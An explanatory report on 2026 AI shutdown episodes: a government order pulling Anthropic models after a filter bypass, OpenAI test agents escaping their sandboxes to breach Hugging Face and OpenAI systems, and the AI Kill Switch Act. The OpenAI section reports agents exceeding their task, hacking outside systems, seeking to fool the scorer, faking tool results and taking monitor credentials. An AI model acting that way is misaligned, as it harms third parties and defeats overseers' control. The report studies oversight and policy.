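Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view looks closer to the truth for ordinary users of a hosted model, but no court has ruled on the question. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that a customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned.

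### No standard, findings or hearing

Even if the order was lawful, it gave Anthropic, its customers and other developers little information to act on. The House members asked what evidence the Commerce Department had, who had evaluated it, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. The department had published none of this. The public learned the wording of the letter from a leak. Anthropic spent a day arguing by telephone before the order took effect but had no formal hearing.

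Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Two days before the order, Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. In its June 12 statement, the company asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The administration's informal standard seems to have been capability. An official told Axios that other models did not reach the level of Mythos, and that any future model at or above that level would have to go through the administration first. The threat of an export letter pressures developers to take part in the voluntary review. Asked in July what would happen if a developer stayed away from it, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

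### What the government had seen before the launch

Before Anthropic released Fable 5, it worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers to attack the model's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified officials of the June 9 release date several times and that they did not object.

Other reports contradict the last part. 9to5Mac cites an earlier Axios report that the administration had tried and failed to stop the release. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, add that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before the launch. Some officials may have opposed the release without the government formally objecting, but the published accounts don't establish this.

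The National Security Agency's concern apparently had little to do with Amazon. In the spring Anthropic had given selected organizations access to an earlier Mythos model, and the government had approved a list of 111 more. Anthropic then added about 50, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut that company off when asked, but the episode damaged trust. It may also help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since Amazon's finding concerned Fable 5's filters and Mythos 5 had fewer filters.

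### How serious was Amazon's finding?

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and the model wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", while Anthropic described it as asking the model to read some code and fix what was wrong with it.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit produced the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers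 at Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

The government has never published its account. Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not learn what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion with it. Based on what is public, the finding was a weak reason to withdraw the model, but the government may have had a stronger reason that it did not publish.

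Everyone's test results were essentially correct. Neither the pre-launch testers nor Amazon found a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had said at launch that narrower bypasses would probably turn up. It had set the filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and by its account Amazon's bypass unlocked only requests within that margin. Nobody had agreed before launch how serious a bypass would justify withdrawing the model, so a test could neither clear Fable 5 for release nor give the government a clear reason to recall it.

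Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack then takes, and how easily others could find the technique. Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's bypass would score low on added ability.

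### What changed before the models came back

Anthropic's engineers went to Washington that weekend, and the talks took more than two weeks. On June 26 Lutnick let listed organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

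The technical change was modest. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. That figure concerns a single technique, and an attacker can try more than once. If the classifier blocked exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, somebody who made 100 of them would get through at least once with a probability of

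1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic also watches for patterns of misuse. The company says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier blocks more innocent coding requests than the old one.

Kessler had told Congress that the order was based on a risk evaluation by staff at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, not on a phone call. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the order.

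Anthropic's commitments probably mattered more than the classifier. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The government thus negotiated something close to a pre-deployment testing duty for one company. Lawyers at Spencer Fane note that the letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

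### The shutdown in five steps

The government depended on an outside company with privileged access to officials to detect the problem. Amazon had found a weakness in the filters, not an attack in progress, and its warning reached the cabinet because Jassy happened to be on a call. The decision then took about a day, which would be impressive in an emergency but here left little time to check whether other models could do the same thing.

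Taking the models offline took four hours and 38 minutes from the letter, or about nine hours from the 1 p.m. call. Anthropic could not do it alone, because Amazon had to revoke access on its own cloud. Even a willing developer with full control of the weights was therefore slower than the phrase "kill switch" suggests, and nine hours would be a long time if an agent were in the middle of a cyberattack. Much of the delay, however, may have been spent on lawyers and last appeals to the White House.

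There is no public sign that the government confirmed the stop. The best independent evidence of it is Willison's script, which tested one route to one of the two models. Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised customers to check whether their suppliers could still route requests to a suspended model. Users kept whatever they had learned from Fable 5 in its three days online. Anthropic had required that customer data for the model be kept for 30 days, so it could at least look for other people using the bypass.

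### A company that refused, or a copy somewhere else

Anthropic refused a spoken demand to withdraw the models and took them offline only after a written order with criminal penalties. It complied with that order within hours while disputing the facts, but it is an American company that had just filed to list its shares and had publicly endorsed a government power of this kind. Penalties can punish a company for refusing, but they can't themselves shut down a model. A developer that thought the order unlawful could have kept its model running and asked a court to block the order, and it might have won, given the arguments about "release".

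The order also worked because the weights were in few places. A licence requirement would have had no effect on downloaded or stolen copies. The order did not affect other developers' models. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the models that reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests, and it stayed available throughout.

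## The OpenAI agents that left their test environment in July 2026

When the Commerce Department's letter arrived, Anthropic knew which models it had to stop and where they were running. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and OpenAI didn't know for more than a week that it needed to stop them.

### What OpenAI was testing

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, a model must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI (2026) ran it without the filters that normally prevent hacking, to measure the most its models could do. The company uses such results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

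On July 7 and 8, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. About 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

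The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, which makes those tasks impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

### Warnings from May to July

The sandboxes all got software packages from one server, which could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent first left a message for other agents on that server on May 12, during training. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet without permission.

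On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server, and on July 5 responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

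The earliest agents in METR's data started at about 21:00 UTC that evening, and agents were on the internet again by 00:06. The rebuild had fixed the known holes in the server. But the research model had trained during the weeks when the first message board existed, and its agents soon set up another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand what communication between agents meant.

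### What the agents did

METR counts about 1,200 agents that communicated with each other between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. That is a small share of all the agents OpenAI launched, but more than 90% of those already active on the message board joined quickly.

The attack began on July 11. By OpenAI's account, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected passwords and keys for the company's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They went from a single server process to high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They copied private test data too, some of it into public repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports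 no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

In some ways, the breach of OpenAI's own systems was worse. On July 19, agents gained full administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Some of these agents ran on a second unreleased model. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or products.

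### Why they did it

OpenAI first said on July 21 that the agents wanted the solutions to their tasks, but METR found a different motive. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. So they spent most of their effort finding out how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and they hoped that Hugging Face's systems would hold clues.

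METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 appeared to be trying mainly to learn about the scorer, and about 30 to find solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its answer. The agents could have passed by submitting what they had, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

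These figures are approximate. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could cover and could redact non-public information. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read some 1,300 very long transcripts. METR warns that Sol's summaries may be too charitable, because it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

### From the first breach to the last copy

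| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet from the rebuilt environment |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents obtain secrets from a Hugging Face server |
| July 12, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at once |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 19, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
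| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| July 23 | Staff report the research model's whole family shut down |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

Hugging Face noticed the breach first, about two days after it began, with the help of AI that sorts its security signals. It tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their filters misclassified its investigators as attackers and blocked their requests. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines.

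On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, but the companies didn't combine their evidence until July 20. OpenAI's alert on July 19 came more than eight days after the first breach and concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI. As far as the published accounts show, OpenAI never detected the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

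No official took part in the decision to stop the test. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it didn't know whose agents they were. The incident prompted the AI Kill Switch Act, but the bill's power to issue orders would have been useless before July 20 because nobody knew whom to order. OpenAI's own staff could have stopped the test on June 27.

After the July 19 alert, OpenAI took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the test runs. During that time the agents read the 956 secrets and took over parts of the test environment. One of them also solved its assigned task, three minutes before the responders began stopping the runs. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents resisted being stopped, so OpenAI lost control mainly in the sense that it didn't know what its agents were doing.

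The largest shutdown may have been accidental. Around 01:30 on July 12, many agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, but it doesn't know which one. The attack then shrank considerably, which METR attributes partly to these exits and partly to the agents finding little that helped them fool the scorer.

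OpenAI staff first reported on July 23 that the research model's family had been shut down, but they were wrong. Six days later, the company found another version still handling a little traffic. OpenAI had missed it even though it was looking for its own model on its own machines. METR's terms of reference excluded OpenAI's response, so the only public source for most of these times is OpenAI itself.

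### What stopping could not undo

Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, but it could not take back the private code and data that the agents had copied elsewhere. OpenAI had to remove files from an outside storage account that agents had used. It also traced four accounts on four other services that the agents had entered with passwords exposed on the internet.

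On July 19, a new group of agents found keys that the July 13 attackers had left on the package server and used them to regain administrator access without repeating the earlier group's work. Stopping the first group had not prevented this. A shutdown law that only requires stopping the agents would not cover removing what they leave behind.

### Which precautions could have helped

Better containment is the obvious remedy. Every sandbox depended on the same package server, so a weakness in that server gave the agents in all of them a way out. OpenAI now runs high-risk tests in separate virtual machines with two independent layers of network restrictions, and is isolating or replacing the services the machines share. But the agents found previously unknown flaws in the old defences, and a more capable model may find flaws in the new ones.

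Filters that block hacking would have spoiled the test, which measured hacking ability, but a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and alerts a person would not have. OpenAI already had such monitors, mostly for its employees' coding agents. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

That estimate is plausible but was made with hindsight, and an alert only helps if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's staff investigated an alert on June 27 and let the test continue. Monitors also need trustworthy records. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked, all in small and obvious trials, but could not rule out that it had missed subtler fakes. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors see.

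The new rule for stopping may therefore matter more than the new monitors. If OpenAI's responders can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, the company now expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers, and tools to halt every test of a given type at once. Both would have been useful to responders on July 19. The agents must not have access to any of these controls, which is a concern because agents have already held administrator rights and the monitoring tool's credentials.

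An easier precaution is to tell the models to stay within set limits. OpenAI found afterwards that running the models with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software can cut attempts to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. It would be unwise to rely on this alone, because the original instructions had already told the agents to use only the specified weakness.

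### What a testing duty would have changed

A duty to test models before release would not have prevented the incident, because the harm came from a test. The duty would not have applied to the research model, since OpenAI had no plans to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, but customers got a version with filters that the test version lacked, so even if the product had passed its safety tests, OpenAI would have learned little about the risk inside the company.

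A testing duty could make such incidents more common. Developers run capability tests on their most powerful models with the safeguards off, often for days, so a law that requires more of these tests creates more chances for a model to escape. This is a good reason for the law to cover how developers test, but a weaker reason to test less, since developers need to know what their models can do before releasing them.

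Rules on internal deployment might not have covered the incident either, because OpenAI was still testing these agents and had not put them to real work. A shutdown duty like SB 1047's, which began before training, would have applied in time, but OpenAI could already stop its models. To cover this case, a law would have to require secure conditions from the moment a developer gives a capable model tools, whether for training, testing or work.

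No American AI law in force in July 2026 appears to have specifically required an isolated test environment, live monitoring or an automatic stop. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, but it does not specify the precautions. The state has since sued OpenAI, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The EU's AI Act imposes general duties to manage risks and secure models, but lawyers disagree on whether these extend to research tests. The European Commission has reportedly asked OpenAI how it contains such tests.

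The Decoder reports that, according to METR, some Anthropic agents have also escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones. In the OpenAI case, the company invited the investigators voluntarily, but they could not examine why its safeguards failed.

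## The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act has a sponsor from each party in the House of Representatives, the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, who introduced it on July 23, 2026. The bill would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors wrote that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the export order against Anthropic and the break-in at Hugging Face. But the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its own models as the intruders, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch'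 Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The break-in drew attention to the bill, but the drafters presumably wrote it without knowing about the incident, and the text fits the incident badly.

The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Otherwise it lapses and he would have to reintroduce it, though he would then be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that his party controls. The bill does not require testing. *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Lieu is preparing separate legislation on testing and disclosure, which he plans to release before the end of the year.

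### Which companies and models

The U.S. House bill defines a "covered technology" as an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing at current U.S. cloud prices. The bill applies to a company that meets three conditions. The company must operate a covered technology or a system that contains one. It must offer that technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must also have taken in at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

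These conditions cover any company that runs a model and sells access to it, even if another company developed the model. Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its own cloud, so it would also need a switch if it earned $500 million a year from them. This is sensible because Anthropic could not complete the June shutdown without Amazon.

The revenue test uses the previous year's figures, so it misses new companies. A start-up that released its first model in January 2027 could earn billions that year and stay outside the law until January 2028. An established developer would get no such delay for a new model, because the duties apply to any covered technology "of such covered entity", and the company's older models would already have made it a covered entity.

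Under the same wording, a company that qualifies through its commercial models would probably also need a working switch for its unreleased ones. A company must offer third parties access to be covered, but the bill's definition of the technology has no such condition. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill differently, as covering only systems offered to third parties. Including unreleased models could make a large difference, since most of the agents in the later part of the July attack ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

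Lieu has conceded that the bill, as written, does not affect open-weight models. In a CNBC interview reproduced in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he called them "a difficult problem" because people can change a model however they like once they have downloaded it. A company that earned enough from hosting an open-weight model would still need a switch for the copies on its own servers. The bill also exempts companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

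### How much computing $100 million buys

The bill sets its computing threshold in dollars, so the number of operations it represents depends on the price of computing. Suppose that a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40% of that speed in training. These are assumptions for illustration, chosen to be close to Nvidia's H100 chip. Then $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours, and

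C = (4 × 10⁷ hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is between the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and the 10²⁶ that California has used. If the cost of an operation then halves every two years, the threshold moves like this:

| Years from now | What $100 million buys (FLOP) | Cost of training a 10²⁶ FLOP model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | $174 million |
| 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $87 million |
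| 4 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | $43 million |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | $22 million |

A model at 10²⁶ FLOP would be well over the threshold at first and under it two years later. The bill bases coverage on what the computing "would" cost at the prevailing price. Read literally, it could stop covering a model that is still in service just because prices fell.

The choice of price also matters today. The 400-billion-parameter model from the start of this reference needed 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 25 million chip-hours on these assumptions. At $2.50 an hour, that costs $62.5 million and the bill doesn't cover the model, but at any price over $4 an hour it does. The Secretary decides the prevailing price, and would also have to decide which chip to price, since newer chips usually do more work per dollar.

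The bill is also unclear about which computing counts. It refers to computing used to "develop" a system, which could include failed experiments and computing used to generate training data. A broad reading would cover considerably more models than one that counts only the final training run.

The drafters anticipated some of this. Every year, the Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology, taking into account what the models can do and how companies make their weights available. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the department's cyber-defence agency. These updates could keep the threshold current if the agency does the work. They could also change the bill's reach considerably, including for open-weight models.

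### What the companies would have to build

A covered company would need the technical capability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down. The bill doesn't define shutdown or explain how it differs from stopping inference. Shutdown might include halting further training, or stopping the agent programs that a company runs alongside the model.

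Suspending particular accounts or patterns of use is the most precise of the four. A company might use it to block one customer, or everyone who asks the model to break into networks. The company must be able to suspend an account that it or the Secretary has identified as posing a risk of a covered incident, a breach of the law or a breach of the company's terms of service.

The sponsors also describe the bill as requiring companies to be able to slow their models down, but the text only requires the Secretary to consider such a rule. The Secretary must consider requiring a graduated set of measures, from throttling a model to moving its users to an earlier version, and could decide against it. The bill also sets no time limit for a shutdown. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes systems that companies can power off immediately, but a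 company that needed nine hours, as Anthropic arguably did in June, would comply unless the rules were stricter.

The bill also does not require a drill. The department could investigate and subpoena documents to check a company's claims about its switch, but it would have no duty to do so before an emergency. Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so it would be hard for anyone outside the government to check those claims.

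The bill gives this duty more force than SB 1047 did. California could not have fined a developer for a missing switch until something went wrong. The House bill would allow fines of up to $2 million for each day a developer lacks a switch, or $730 million a year, even if no harm has occurred.

However, a violation caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This exception is reasonable for a bug found in a routine check, but if a defect made the switch fail during an emergency, the company could argue that it had 30 days to repair it.

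### The order and the appeal

The bill's time limits are easier to compare side by side.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The department issues binding rules on shutdown capability | 90 days after enactment, then every year |
| The department publishes voluntary standards for shutting a model down | 180 days after enactment |
| A company reports a covered incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
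| A company asks the Secretary to reconsider an order | 48 hours after the order |
| The Secretary answers | 5 days after the request; no answer means no |
| A company asks the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order | 60 days after the order |

The 15-day deadline for reporting an incident looks far too long. SB 1047 allowed 72 hours. In July, Hugging Face shut the agents out only about two days after they first stole secrets from it. The Secretary can act on information from other sources, but under this deadline a company could lawfully report an emergency after it was over.

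After determining that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary may order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their agreement. The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order.

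The department must then verify the confirmation. This requirement is the best provision in the bill, and SB 1047 had nothing comparable. In July, OpenAI's staff reported that a whole family of models had been shut down while one version was still running. An inspector with access to the company's records might have found that version sooner.

A request for reconsideration does not suspend the order, so a company could be offline for a week before the department answered or let the deadline pass. The bill doesn't specify whether the appeals court could suspend the order in the meantime, though courts ordinarily have that power.

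The bill has no provision for ending an order, such as an expiry date or a test that a company could pass to get its model back. Anthropic had the same problem with a letter that applied "until further notice". The bill also has no specific provision for cleaning up what an agent has left behind, such as the keys that a second group of OpenAI's agents found and used on July 19.

### What counts as an incident

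Everything depends on the Secretary finding that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill lists four kinds:

1. sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a covered technology down;
2. conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
3. concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
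4. a loss-of-control scenario, in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of loss of control include a model that changes its own safety restrictions without permission and one that gains access to its own weights.

The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls the bar for government action high, "at least on paper". That is true only of the criteria for deaths and economic damage. A model that hid a single action from a monitor would meet the definition even if nobody was hurt. So when a model misbehaves on its own, the "has occurred" requirement does not necessarily mean that the government acts too late.

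The Act could easily apply too late to a model that does what the wrong person asks. Amazon's researchers got past the filters on Fable 5 in June, and the model answered their requests. As far as anyone has shown publicly, it did not resist a shutdown, hide anything or pursue a goal of its own, and it caused no deaths or large losses. The bill would therefore not have authorised the June order, and Commerce would have had to use export controls again. The sponsors' press release mentions models with "insufficient guardrails", but none of the bill's four kinds of incident covers a weak guardrail until somebody has exploited it to do enormous damage.

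In an August opinion piece, *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, Lieu (2026) compares the power with recalls of contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. But regulators can recall a car because it has a dangerous defect, without waiting for ten people to die. The comparison is a good argument for a broader power than the one in his bill. The bill's clause on graduated measures has suitable wording, "evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident", but the clause on orders doesn't use it.

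### Whether the July break-in would count

An incident counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods to find flaws in an AI system.

The July break-in arguably counts as an incident. OpenAI's environment was no longer controlled by the time its agents reached the internet. Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test, and the company had not agreed to take part. On this reading, the agents left the red-teaming exercise when they left the sandbox. They would then have met the definition of loss of control fairly easily, because OpenAI wanted them to solve the tasks, while many were trying to find out how to fool the scorer.

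The difficulty is that the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". Red-teaming is structured testing in a controlled environment, so "other" structured testing would seem to include tests without one. ExploitGym was structured, with set tasks and automatic scoring, and the agents were still working on those tasks when they broke into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast also mentions the exclusion alongside the fact that the breach began during a test.

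A court could rule either way, but the more natural reading seems to be that the exclusion applies. If so, the bill would have given the department no power over the incident its sponsors cite most often. Lieu also cites disclosures by Anthropic and Meta that their models had exploited weaknesses in outside systems, but those incidents also happened during testing.

The exclusion is useful because it protects experiments in which researchers deliberately tempt models to sabotage a shutdown or hide what they are doing. Without it, every successful experiment would be a reportable incident and possible grounds for an order, so developers would have a reason to run fewer of them. A narrower exclusion could protect this research just as well. For example, it could end as soon as a model acted on a system whose owner had not agreed to the test.

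### How anyone could show that a model hid something

The concealment trigger covers capabilities, intentions and actions, which are not equally hard to prove. A hidden action leaves evidence elsewhere. If a model deleted a log entry, investigators could compare the log with records the model could not reach, such as those of a company it had attacked.

Establishing that a model hid a capability is harder. If a model fails a task and later succeeds with a better prompt, it may have been holding back, or the first prompt may have been poor. Investigators would need controlled comparisons to tell which. If the model hid the ability only during tests, the testing exclusion would apply.

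Intention is even harder to establish. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and some of OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but a model hiding its intention would presumably not write it down. Courts infer people's intentions from their behavior, and the Secretary could do the same with a model that behaved well only when it had reason to think somebody was watching. To confirm this, investigators would want to run the same model again with and without signs that somebody was watching. But the company's duty to preserve the weights begins only when the Secretary issues the order, which requires first finding that an incident occurred.

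Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The company designed 40 simulated attacks and ran its monitor on them ten times. The monitor caught 8 of the attacks every time, 12 only sometimes, and 20 never. If a real agent got past such a monitor, investigators could not tell from the miss alone whether the agent had hidden anything or the monitor was just not very good.

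The reporting duty makes this worse. A company must report concealment once it "becomes aware" of it, so a company with a poor monitor has less to report than one with a good monitor. Read very literally, the duty could also require too many reports, because a model that leaves a step out of its written account has arguably concealed an action from whatever reads that account, and this may happen constantly. The bill sets no standard of proof, so the Secretary would have wide discretion over which omissions to treat as incidents.

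### What it would cost to defy an order

Ignoring an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. For a company with $50 billion a year in revenue, that is not very much:

$50 billion / 365 ≈ $137 million a day

$20 million / $137 million ≈ 0.15

The maximum fine of $20 million for each day of defiance equals about three and a half hours of the company's revenue. If all of that revenue came from the model in question, and more than about 15% of it was left after the cost of running the model, the company would lose more by obeying the order than by paying the fine. For the smallest company the bill covers, with revenue of $500 million a year, the same fine is about two weeks' revenue. A fine set as a share of revenue would avoid this disparity.

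A company that defies an order risks more than the fine. The Secretary can ask the Attorney General to sue for "appropriate relief", which would presumably include a court order to stop the model. Executives who ignore a court order can go to jail. Defying the government during an emergency would also frighten customers and investors. For these reasons, most large companies would probably obey.

But a lawsuit takes time, and the department can impose the fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. During the first hours of an emergency, a company that thought the order was mistaken could keep its model running and easily afford the fine. Anthropic complied in June with a letter that threatened criminal penalties. The bill's penalties are civil, so on paper it gives the government less leverage than existing export rules do.

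### The switch as a target

A control that can stop a model for every user would be valuable to an attacker. A 2024 proposal for remotely renewable licences on AI chips, summarised on Slashdot, came with a warning that criminals might exploit such a kill switch if it was badly made. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool, which raises the concern that AI systems might also gain access to a kill switch.

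Companies that host models need shutdown controls anyway, so some of the risk of intruders misusing them would exist without the bill. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt anything from a single request to a company's entire account. Anyone who stole access to its control panel could do the same. OpenAI is working towards shutdown procedures that run without a human, which would remove another obstacle for an intruder able to trigger them.

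The bill keeps these controls with the companies and gives the government no remote access. The objection would be much stronger against what some of the bill's supporters want. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues that governments should have switches too, and suggests that there could also be an international one.

The bill sets no security standard for the switch and no way for a company to authenticate an order. A forged order could take a widely used model offline. The department could address both problems in its rules, and should do so before the duty takes effect. Under the bill's timetable, the voluntary standards for shutting down a model could arrive three months after the binding rules.

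### Services that depend on the model

In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a group of lawyers and technologists argue that a kill switch will not solve the problem its supporters fear and will create new dangers for infrastructure on which the US economy depends. They favor rigorous testing, secure design and resilience instead.

Lieu answers that the response is "graduated by design", with restrictions first and a shutdown only when nothing less will do. The bill's text only partly supports this. The Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the clause on emergency orders doesn't repeat that requirement. It requires action proportionate to the *incident*, which is different from weighing the harm that the shutdown itself would do. CISA's director would probably consider that harm anyway,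 since the agency's job is to protect infrastructure, but the bill should require it.

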